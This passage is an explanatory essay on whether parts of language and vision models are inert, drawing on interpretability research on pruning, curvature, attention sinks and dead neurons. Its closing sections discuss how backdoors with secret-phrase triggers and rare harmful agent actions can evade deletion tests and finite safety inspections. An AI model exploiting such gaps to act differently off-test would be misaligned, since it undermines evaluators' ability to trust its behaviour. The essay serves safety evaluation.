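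Random variation in training can also keep nearly useless weights large. Each step uses an estimate of the loss's slope from a small sample of text, so the estimate is noisy. Adam, a popular training method, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. A weight with a tiny, random effect on the loss therefore moves about as far per step as an important one. If its steps are purely random and about η in size, it eventually fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of √(η/2λ), or about 0.04 with the numbers above. Weights in GPT-2 started with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a nearly useless weight could end up larger than it began.

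Normalization layers, which rescale a list of activations to a standard size, cause the opposite problem. Some transformers apply one to the numbers that determine which tokens an attention head reads. In these models, shrinking all the weights that produce those numbers by 95% would have almost no effect on the output. A small weight can also matter because it multiplies a large activation. Yin and colleagues found that removing the smallest weights noticeably worsened performance on hard tasks.

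### Curvature

*Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), by Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla, proposed a better way to choose weights for pruning. At a minimum of the loss, small changes in a weight have almost no effect at first, and the damage then grows with the square of the change. Setting weight *w*ᵢ to zero raises the loss by about

½ *H*ᵢᵢ *w*ᵢ²,

where *H*ᵢᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. If a weight of 0.01 has a curvature of 10,000, removing it costs 0.5. If a weight of 1 has a curvature of 0.01, removing it costs only 0.005. Pruning by size alone would remove the wrong one.

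The formula is only an approximation, since zeroing a large weight isn't a small change. It also treats weights separately. Suppose two weights *u* and *v* both equal 1 and the loss is (*u* + *v* − 2)². The formula correctly gives an increase in loss of 1 for removing either weight alone, but removing both increases the loss by 4.

Another problem is that curvature is averaged over data. A weight with a curvature of 1,000 on one token in 100,000 and zero on the rest has an average curvature of 0.01. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested what such low-curvature parts of a model do.

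They studied OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training text is public. They split some of its feed-forward weight matrices into components that each respond to one direction in the input and write to one direction in the output. They estimated each component's curvature by running the model on about 20 million tokens. They then removed the lowest-curvature components from two matrices in each of three layers, keeping enough components to account for 60% of the total curvature.

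Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a set of memorized passages from its training data when given the first 64 tokens. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of them exactly. It also lost most of a separate set of famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the edit. Other abilities held up much better:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
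| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In mathematics, the edit mostly damaged arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. The model's recall of facts fell most for rarer kinds. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

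The same team's explainer for Goodfire, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes why memorized text ends up in low-curvature components. The loss on a single memorized passage is very sensitive to certain changes in the weights, but these changes differ from passage to passage, so a change that ruins one passage has little effect on the average loss. Components that many inputs share have higher average curvature because changing them affects many predictions.

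The edit raised average loss on ordinary text by about 6%. A simpler method that ignores curvature suppressed memorized text about equally well in this model, though it did worse on quotations in a smaller one. Merullo and colleagues also can't tell whether the edited model fails at arithmetic because the edit removed memorized sums or because it removed precise machinery that few other tasks use.

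In either case, low average curvature doesn't show that a component is inert. These components stored rare facts and helped the model add. Someone who removed them as junk and tested only logical reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

The same team's experiment on an image classifier shows that components useful in training can be harmful afterwards. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing them. Removing low-curvature components cut its recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67% to 71.7%. Training had favored these components because they lowered the training loss.

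### Counting effective parameters

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with redundant parameters, offers a way to estimate how many parameters a network effectively uses. The small changes to a network's weights that raise the loss by less than some amount ε form a set whose volume shrinks with ε, roughly in proportion to ε*ᵏ*. The exponent *k* is called the learning coefficient.

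If the data fix the value of every parameter, each one contributes ½ to the coefficient *k*, so a network with *d* parameters has *k* = *d*/2. A direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss contributes nothing. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the change contributes ¼, because the loss is very flat near the minimum. Doubling *k* therefore gives a kind of effective parameter count.

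In the earlier example, the loss (*u* + *v* − 2)² depends only on the sum of the two weights, so *k* is ½ and the effective parameter count is one. Yet setting either weight to zero raises the loss. A network could therefore have half as many effective parameters as actual ones even if deleting any single weight would make it perform worse.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared the estimated coefficient with how coarsely they could round a model's weights before the loss rose by 0.5. They tested Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at many points in training. Over much of training, the number of distinct values the weights needed grew almost linearly with the estimated coefficient, so the estimate carries some information about redundancy. But the researchers warn that the estimate probably differs from the true coefficient. A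 loss increase of 0.5 is also large, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right token by 0.61.

The standard method estimates the coefficient by making random changes to the weights. In tests reported in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) also found that these changes moved each weight by several times its own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the method was no longer measuring the neighborhood of the trained model.

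They used much smaller changes to measure all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B. On a task that required choosing the right closing bracket, ablating components with higher coefficients tended to do more damage. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that both measures put the components in the same order. For brackets in natural text, it was only 0.16.

There was also no clear boundary between directions the model used and ones it didn't. A direction counted as used if it had enough curvature, and over part of the range, lowering that threshold 100-fold raised the count about 16-fold. An effective parameter count for a real model therefore partly reflects the researcher's choice of threshold.

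Redundancy complicates curvature measurements, as it does deletion tests. The eight attention heads in the model's first layer can partly replace one another, and ablating them together did far more harm than expected from ablating each one separately. During training, changes in the heads' combined curvature followed changes in the effects of the separate ablations but were almost unrelated to the effect of ablating all eight together.

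### Bits per parameter

Another approach is to measure how much information a network can store. A model that already stores as much as it can might seem to have no idle parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The researchers could also calculate exactly how many bits each string contained. As they added strings, the amount a model memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. This figure is a lower bound, because better training might have made the models memorize more.

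Other experiments give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues note in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) that the figure is only 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per parameter, also a lower bound, in a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter when small transformers memorized random labels.

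Basareh and colleagues doubt that networks can store only a fixed number of bits per parameter. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly, showing each candidate every fact up to 40,000 times. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the model also had a table with an entry for every name in the facts, and this table grew as they added facts. Much of the information was probably in the table, so the result doesn't show that a model's other weights can store facts almost without limit.

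Training pushes real language models to use their capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. It can't memorize more than a tiny part of that text, so wasting parameters would make its predictions worse.

An average capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter still doesn't show that every parameter is in use. The average would be the same if half the parameters stored 7.2 bits each and the other half stored nothing, which is possible because weights usually have 16 bits. Capacity grows steadily with model size, which implies that the extra parameters in a larger model aren't all idle, but a constant fraction of parameters could be idle at every size.

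A model can also have spare precision without having spare parameters. In tests by Morris and colleagues, doubling each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* found that 8-bit weights did not reduce capacity, but 4-bit weights reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The same study suggests that parameters inactive on one token often store facts used on others. Its mixture-of-experts models used 8.8% of their parameters on any one token, yet ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

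### When weights can show that a part is inert

Low curvature shows only that a part had little effect on the data a researcher used. Even zero curvature on ordinary text doesn't rule out a backdoor. The learning coefficient has the same weakness. Capacity describes whole models rather than particular parts.

The size of the weights can sometimes support a stronger conclusion. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are exactly zero, it adds nothing to the residual stream on any input. Weight decay rarely shrinks weights to exactly zero, but when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both small, a researcher can calculate the most it could contribute.

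Some simple neurons output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If such a neuron reads a vector of 4,096 numbers that a normalization layer has scaled to length 64, its contribution can't be longer than 64 times the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing weight vector. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, each weight vector has a length of about 1.28 and the limit is about 105. If weight decay shrinks all the weights to 5% of that size, the limit falls to about 0.26.

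A limit of 0.26 may be negligible in a residual stream with a length in the hundreds, but the effects of thousands of such neurons could add up, and later layers could amplify a small difference. Unlike a deletion test, the calculation covers every possible input, including a secret phrase that nobody has thought to try.

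## Network components that looked like noise and turned out to do work

Interpretability researchers have several times found a function for a part of a network that looked like noise. Each discovery took an experiment on that particular part, just as biologists had to study individual transposons to find the few that had become switches for genes. The well-known cases are the surprising ones, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the unexplained remainder has a function. Researchers have also found parts that do seem to be idle.

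### Negative activations

Some older language models use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative, so an input of −1 has the same effect as an input of −5. Engineers later switched to smoother functions, mainly because these made training easier, but many interpretability researchers kept treating negative inputs as "off".

Most current open models use gated neurons, which compute two inputs from the residual stream, called the gate and the up input. The neuron's activation is

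*a* = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

SiLU is close to *x* when *x* is large and positive, and close to zero when *x* is very negative. In between it dips slightly below zero, reaching a minimum of about −0.28 when *x* is about −1.28. The two inputs can each be positive or negative, so there are four combinations:

| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.73 | 2.92 |
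| 1 | −4 | 0.73 | −2.92 |
| −1 | 4 | −0.27 | −1.08 |
| −1 | −4 | −0.27 | 1.08 |

The last row is a double negative, in which two negative inputs produce a positive activation. If the neuron used ReLU instead of SiLU, the last two activations would be zero.

Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a neuron that is easiest to understand when both of its inputs are negative. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded each neuron's strongest activations separately for the four combinations of positive and negative inputs. This neuron, in the final layer, promotes the word "again" when its activation is positive. They found no obvious pattern in the text when both inputs were positive. Both inputs were negative on 17% of tokens, and the strongest activations in this group often came where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once".

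These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's activations overall ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. A tool that listed only the strongest activations would have missed them. The evidence comes from the neuron's weights and activations rather than from switching it off, so it shows what the neuron adds and when, but not how much the model depends on it.

A negative activation can also matter when the gate is positive. For example, the neuron that adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel has a negative activation, so it adds the reverse of its fixed vector, and this reversed vector promotes "John". Earlier research commonly used automated descriptions of when a neuron activates. Shone and Dunlap point out that a description of this kind for the "John" neuron doesn't mention John.

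Double negatives are easy to discard by accident because they tend to be small. With an up input of −4, a negative gate can't produce an activation above about 1.1, while a positive gate can produce one of any size. When Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations, they would therefore have tended to remove double negatives. They describe restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, which implies that silencing weak activations had harmed reasoning more than one would expect from the 2.9% rise in average loss. But restoring any set of activations should repair some damage, so the best evidence that double negatives are special would be that they repair more than the same number of ordinary activations of similar strength.

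### Negative inputs and grammar

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment on negative inputs, in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They studied a small group called Wasserstein neurons, whose inputs don't follow a bell curve. These neurons tend to respond very differently to nearly identical inputs.

The token pairs that one neuron in Pythia 1.4B separated most were mainly grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both inputs were negative, but one was much more negative than the other. A smooth activation function such as SiLU preserves some of that difference, turning −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, while ReLU turns both into zero.

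To test whether models use this difference, the researchers set negative inputs to zero just before the smooth function. In the gated models, they did this to the gate. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so doubling it adds 0.69 to the loss. Changing 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 8B required changing 5%.

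They then tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ slightly, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. One set of tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs, and another has about 350,000.

A loss of grammar alone wouldn't show that these neurons are special, because a badly damaged model may do worse at everything. Kong and colleagues therefore used two controls. One changed the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The other changed enough of the least unusual neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount:

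| Model | Wasserstein neurons changed | Other neurons changed for a similar rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% | 20% |

Only the change to the Wasserstein neurons caused a large drop in grammatical accuracy, and the drop was smaller in Qwen than in the other two models. On tests unrelated to grammar, the second control did more damage than the change to the Wasserstein neurons. The two groups of neurons therefore seem to support different abilities, and the negative inputs in the control group also contributed to performance.

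In Llama, the extra errors fell mainly on punctuation and grammatical words, such as "the" and auxiliary verbs. Errors on nouns and main verbs rose much less. The early layers mattered most. Changing Wasserstein neurons in only the first four layers raised the error rate by 20% on words like "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative such as "nobody" earlier in the sentence.

The researchers also tracked the neurons through the training of Pythia models. In most of these models, the neurons became unusual within about 50 billion tokens. In Pythia 1.4B, zeroing their negative inputs harmed the model's grammar more as the neurons developed.

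Like zero ablation, the experiment can remove a steady output that later layers depend on. The Wasserstein neurons may also have had larger or more frequent negative values than the control neurons. These problems could exaggerate the overall damage, but they don't easily explain why it affected grammar in particular.

The explanation in terms of pairs is also weaker for Llama than for Pythia. In Llama, the pairs that the neurons separated most strongly usually had one positive and one negative input. Pairs with two negative inputs were more common in the early layers, where zeroing negative inputs also did the most harm to grammar. This is only a correlation across layers, but it fits the researchers' account.

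### Neurons that adjust confidence

Researchers often interpret a neuron by checking which words it promotes. A transformer's last step multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which gives every possible next token a score. Multiplying a neuron's fixed vector by the same matrix shows which scores the neuron raises or lowers.

Some neurons in the final layer barely change any token's score relative to the others, so they look useless by that measure. But they have unusually large weights, which is odd because weight decay shrinks weights that don't help. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these neurons work. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, after the measure of how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens.

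The neurons work through the rescaling just before the output matrix. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, (*x*, *y*), and there are only two possible next words. The output matrix gives "tea" a score of *x* and "coffee" a score of −*x*, and doesn't use *y*. The *y* direction is the matrix's null space, the set of all directions that the matrix doesn't use in computing the scores.

Suppose also that the model always rescales the stream to a length of 2, and that the stream starts as (3, 0). A neuron then adds (0, 4):

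| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before rescaling | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Stream after rescaling | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Scores for "tea" and "coffee" | 2 and −2 | 1.2 and −1.2 |
| Probability of "tea" | 98.2% | 91.7% |
| Loss if the next word is "tea" | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Loss if the next word is "coffee" | 4.02 | 2.49 |

The neuron wrote only to the direction that the output matrix ignores, but it made the stream longer, so the rescaling shrank *x*. "Tea" is still the top prediction, but with less confidence. The neuron raises the loss by about 0.07 when "tea" is right and lowers it by 1.53 when "tea" is wrong, so it reduces the average loss if "tea" is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

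In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, about a dozen of which have almost no effect through the output matrix. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons wrote almost entirely to those few directions. To test the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test with the amount of rescaling fixed. Fixing it made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it substantially reduced the change in loss, in some cases to a small fraction of what it had been.

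The researchers also gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. On the second pass, the model can copy the first and become very confident. One entropy neuron became more active and limited this confidence. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its first-pass average, entropy fell by up to 70%.

On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented some very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Removing it could therefore improve a model's score on an easy test while making the model overconfident on a hard one.

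These results are from 2024 and mostly concern models that are now old, although Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in five model families, including Llama 2 7B. Newer models still usually rescale the residual stream before the output matrix, so the mechanism remains possible in them. A direction that the output matrix doesn't use is inert only if later layers don't use it either and whatever a neuron writes there is too small to affect the rescaling.

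### Directions that support attention sinks

Neurons in earlier layers can also write to directions that the output matrix filters out almost entirely. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied this in Llama 2 models, ranking directions by how strongly the output matrix amplifies them. It called the lowest 5% "dark", which is 256 of 5,120 dimensions in the 13-billion-parameter model.

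Cancedda tested one possible explanation, that some components are useless and the model had learned to send their output where it would do no harm. If so, removing the dark part of the stream should barely change the loss. On 405 prompts, removing directions that were dark for both the input and output matrices did more harm than removing the same number of random directions, at least until about halfway through the model.

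The dark directions turned out to support attention sinks, which Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues had described in 2023. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, and the shares must add up to 1, even when there is nothing useful to copy. In that case, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text and contributes little of substance. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one early feed-forward layer adds a very large and almost entirely dark vector to this token. Later heads use that vector to locate the token and put their spare attention there.

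Cancedda checked this explanation by swapping the dark parts of the stream between different texts instead of removing them. The swap gave the wrong dark content to every token except the first, whose content is the same in every text. It did not cause the sudden damage that removing the dark directions had caused. The damage returned when Cancedda removed the dark part from the first token alone, so the important dark content was mostly on that token.

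When Cancedda disrupted the model's sink, it responded to a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska with strings like "the E, the S, the E, the S". With other directions removed but the dark ones left alone, it wrote a coherent passage about how large grizzlies grow.

Removing many of the directions that the output matrix amplifies more strongly did less damage. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, while keeping the dark 5%, raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. This lowered the typical probability of the right token by 24%, but the text could still make sense.

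Later work shows that a model can solve this problem another way. In 2025, Zihan Qiu and colleagues trained language models with an extra gate that can turn down an attention head's output when it isn't useful. The average share of attention on the first token fell from about 47% to about 5%. The directions that matter in Llama 2 may therefore not serve the same function in a newer model with gates.

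### Background patches in image models

Vision transformers use nearly empty parts of an image in a similar way. These models divide an image into small patches and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues studied bright specks in the attention maps of several large vision transformers. The specks looked like noise and often fell on plain background, such as empty sky.

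In DINOv2, a model from Meta, about 2% of patches had activations roughly ten times as large as the rest. Researchers trained simple classifiers on one patch at a time to test what information these patches held. The classifiers identified aircraft models with about 17% accuracy from an ordinary patch and 79% from an unusual one. But they were worse at predicting where in the image an unusual patch came from, with 23% accuracy against 42% for an ordinary patch.

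Darcet's team concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They then trained new models with a few extra blank tokens, called registers. The bright specks disappeared from the image patches, and the registers stored the information instead. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly, so the model needed somewhere to store this information, but it didn't have to be the background.

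A classifier can show that a patch contains information, but not that the model uses it. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced the contents of the registers with averages that were the same for every image, and the model classified images almost as well as before. At least for this task, the registers seem to work largely as a constant that the other tokens can use, much like an attention sink. The model does use the registers, but describing them as scratch space for each image may be partly wrong.

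In 2025, Nick Jiang and colleagues traced the unusual patches to a small set of neurons. They could make the specks appear on patches they chose by moving these neurons' large activations. Moving the activations to a blank token added after training cleaned up the attention maps without retraining and left the model's performance about the same. This is better evidence than the classifier results because the researchers changed the cause and could predict where the specks would go.

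### Small singular values

Researchers can also break a weight matrix into simpler pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. A piece with a small singular value usually changes the output very little, so a common way to compress a matrix is to remove these pieces.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used random matrices as a control. If the entries of a large matrix are random, nearly all its singular values fall in a predictable range. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the range is from 0.5*s* to 1.5*s*, where *s* depends on the size of the entries and of the matrix. A singular value of 0.3*s* falls outside this range just as one of 1.7*s* does, so training must have made it that small.

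The researchers found singular values both above and below the random range in some matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the direction that each piece reads with the main directions in which the model's activations vary. In one BERT matrix, pieces at both extremes had overlaps above 0.5 (1 is a perfect match). A random direction in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a best match of about 0.12. Pieces with singular values inside the random range had much lower overlaps than those at the extremes.

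Staats and colleagues also removed groups of singular values from BERT and Pythia. Removing values from the regions that differed from the random prediction reduced performance most. In Pythia, the pieces with large singular values matched the activations within the first 1,000 training steps, while the smallest ones matched them only late in training.

Other researchers had found that removing small singular values could improve a model's performance. In 2023, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues removed them from selected matrices in GPT-J, an open language model, and its accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from about 13% to 24%. They had searched for the matrix and the amount of removal that worked best, so the result doesn't mean that small singular values are harmful in general. When they kept only the components with small singular values in the chosen matrix, the model tended to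 answer with very common words or with wrong answers of the right type. These components were therefore affecting the model's answers and making them worse on that test.

Staats and colleagues think the conflicting results depend partly on fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Small singular values could look unimportant before fine-tuning, but removing them afterwards did significant damage, perhaps because this deleted what the model had just learned. Removing them before fine-tuning gives the model a chance to learn the task with what remains.

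The researchers warn that compressing a model after safety training could undo some of that training. The concern is reasonable, but they removed singular values from BERT and Pythia, neither of which had had safety training. The work also doesn't show that everything inside the random range does nothing. The matrices that carry the output of attention heads looked nearly random by this measure, but removing them entirely would also remove everything the heads copy between tokens.

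### Neurons that never fire

Some neurons look idle even after careful checks. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran Meta's OPT models on more than 20 million tokens, including encyclopedia articles, legal documents, mathematics and computer code. OPT models use ReLU, so a neuron's output is either positive or exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model they tested, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never fired.

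Deleting such a neuron changes nothing on the text tested, which is a stronger result than a small rise in average loss. Training can also explain how a neuron gets stuck in this state. If a ReLU neuron is off on every input, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and can't turn the neuron back on.

The dead neurons, which never activated, were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly detect simple things, such as particular words, and that a large model has more neurons there than it needs.

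Other neurons in the early layers rarely fired but had a clear function. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 neurons that each detected a single word or a few versions of it, such as "weather" and "Weather". More than 80% of these neurons also helped remove the detected word from the residual stream as the model moved from representing the current word to predicting the next. The researchers also found neurons that fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens were. A test that skipped the start of each text would have counted them as dead.

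It is hard to be sure that a neuron is completely dead, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. If a neuron fires at random on one token in 6.7 million, a sample of 20 million tokens has a 5% chance of missing it. Meta trained the OPT models on about 180 billion tokens, so that neuron would have fired about 27,000 times during training, which may be enough for it to learn something.

How inactive a neuron appears also depends on how many examples it is tested on. *Sharing Matters*, a 2024 study of neurons across languages and tasks, reports that of the neurons that were inactive on individual examples in a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10% were inactive on every example. The figure covers only one task, so some of the neurons that stayed inactive may be active on others.

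We can sometimes prove that no input can activate a particular ReLU neuron. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 9,216 numbers in its residual stream, and each feed-forward layer receives a rescaled version with a length of at most about 96, if we count any learned scaling as part of the neuron's weights. A neuron whose incoming weight vector has length 0.5 can therefore receive at most 48 from the stream. If its bias, a constant added to its input, is below −48, no text can activate it. Few neurons are likely to have a bias that extreme, so the test will miss most dead neurons, even if nothing ever activates them.

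Current models with SiLU neurons rarely produce an activation of exactly zero, so researchers can't simply count the neurons that never fire. They have to choose a threshold below which they treat an activation as too small to matter, and the double negatives show how that choice can go wrong.

A better check is to search for text that would activate a silent neuron. The AI agents that Tigges and colleagues used to describe neurons also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Even a large sample, then, may not contain the text that activates a neuron most strongly. The same approach could work for a dead ReLU neuron. Its output is zero, but a researcher can still measure its input and see whether each new text brings the neuron closer to firing.

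## How networks differ from genomes and what a safety inspection may infer

Some of the reasons biologists have for expecting junk in a genome don't apply to networks, because networks come from design and training rather than from mutation and selection.

### Where the bulk comes from

About half of the human genome comes from transposons, which spread by copying themselves. Weights can't copy themselves, and engineers choose how many a network will have before training starts. That number usually stays fixed. Networks therefore lack the largest source of junk DNA, which makes them less likely to contain many weights that do nothing.

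Engineers can still choose a larger size than the network needs. Apart from weight decay, nothing in training removes idle weights, because they don't raise the loss. The cost of running the model gives companies a stronger reason to remove them. A dense model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so removing an idle 30% of the weights would save about 30% of that work. The neurons that never fire in Meta's OPT models suggest that companies don't always find the waste. But the larger Gemma 3 models that inneratom-ai tested needed more neurons on each token than the smaller ones, so at least some of the added size was probably in use.

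Engineers sometimes enlarge a model by copying parts of it, for example by starting several experts in a mixture-of-experts model as duplicates. This resembles the gene duplication that Ohno thought had filled the genome with dead genes. But mutations damage a spare gene, while further training adjusts each copied part of a model to lower the loss, so the copies can develop different functions.

A genome also carries the remains of its evolutionary history. A new language model usually starts from random weights and inherits nothing from older models. But Shone and Dunlap found that later fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the long first stage on general text. A function that helped only in pretraining could therefore survive in the finished model without being useful there, so genomes and networks differ in degree on this point.

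### Mutations and training steps

Mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs. A useful one has to appear by luck, and its carriers then have to leave more descendants. Training computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss on the current batch of text, then changes all the weights at once. If adjusting an idle weight would improve a prediction, training usually pushes it in the right direction, except when the weight belongs to a ReLU neuron that is off on every input. Nothing similar happens to junk DNA, so this difference also makes idle bulk less likely in a network than in a genome.

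In humans, selection can barely act on effects smaller than about one part in 10,000, because chance overwhelms them. Training is noisy too, but it can average the noise over many steps. Suppose the slope of the loss for one weight is *g*, and the random choice of text adds noise 100 times as large at each step. Over 100,000 steps of the simplest training method, the true slope contributes 100,000*g*. The noise partly cancels, typically contributing √100,000 × 100*g*, or about 32,000*g*. The slope's contribution is therefore about three times as large as the noise. This calculation assumes the slope stays constant, and a weight that helps on only a few rare passages would get a much weaker push.

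The argument from mutational load doesn't apply to networks either. A finished network's weights don't mutate and engineers can copy them exactly, so every weight could be important without the network deteriorating. This doesn't show that every weight is important, but it removes one of the main reasons to expect unimportant ones.

### What counts as a region

A stretch of DNA has a specific location on a chromosome, so if one geneticist deletes 70,000 base pairs, another can repeat the deletion, and both will agree on how much of the genome is missing. Weights and neurons also have specific locations in a network, but the network's functions may not line up with them. Arora and colleagues cite Paul Smolensky's 1986 point that the concepts a network computes with need not match individual neurons.

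Suppose that part of the residual stream holds two numbers, *x* and *y*, and that later layers use only their sum. Setting either number to zero usually changes the output, so neither is inert. But a researcher can also describe the same activations by the sum *x* + *y* and the difference *x* − *y*, and half of that description is inert, because changing only the difference never affects the output.

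A basis is the set of directions that a researcher uses to describe activations. The residual stream of many transformers has no natural basis, because an engineer could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a network with the same outputs. Neurons do have a natural basis, because each one applies its activation function to its own inputs. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a neuron's fixed vector is a fairly stable reference point.

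A claim like "40% of this network is junk" is incomplete without a stated basis, because the figure could be different in another basis. The choice of basis also complicates testing, since an inspector who deletes neurons one at a time may never delete the direction that matters or the one that is idle. It doesn't make idle bulk more or less likely.

### Copying and rerunning

Researchers can copy a network, change one part, run both versions on the same text and undo the change afterwards. This makes idle parts easier to find, but it doesn't affect how common they are. Detecting a drop of one percentage point in the survival of mouse pups takes thousands of animals, but if removing part of a network changes the outcome on 1% of prompts, testing 300 prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

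Repeating a run exactly takes some care. Computer chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which can cause small rounding differences. If a model picks its words at random, both runs must use the same random numbers. A model working as an agent may also interact with websites and people that nobody can return to their earlier state.

### What no effect in *n* inputs means

Suppose an inspector switches off part of a model, tries *n* varied inputs and sees no effect on any of them. If the part affects a fraction *p* of such inputs, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small, which falls below 5% once *pn* exceeds about 3. The inspector can therefore be 95% confident that the part affects less than 3/*n* of such inputs. The same bound applies when an inspector looks for bad behavior in the intact model and finds none.

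| Inputs with no effect | Upper limit on the rate | Cases the limit would allow in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The bound assumes that the inputs are independent. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, the effective number of independent inputs may be closer to 100 and the bound closer to 3%. The bound also assumes that the inspector notices every effect. If the measure detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

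Testing many parts can also miss some that have an effect. Of 1,000 parts that each affect 0.03% of inputs, about 50 would show no effect in a test of 10,000 inputs. A part with a perfect backup would show no effect however many inputs were tested.

Most importantly, the limit doesn't apply to other kinds of input. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts are in Swahili, the limit for Swahili prompts is 3%. If none of the prompts contains a certain secret phrase, the test sets no limit for prompts that contain it. The text that testingthewaters wants researchers to try includes glitch tokens, which are odd strings that make a model behave strangely, and documents that developers emphasized in training. An inspector who divided 10,000 inputs evenly among five kinds would get a limit of 0.15% for each.

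These restrictions matter most for rare behavior. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake once in 500 tries will almost certainly make one in a test of 10,000. An agent that damages a computer system once in a million tasks will probably look safe in the same test, although people may give it millions of tasks. The inspector would need 3 million inputs without a case to bring the limit down to one in a million.

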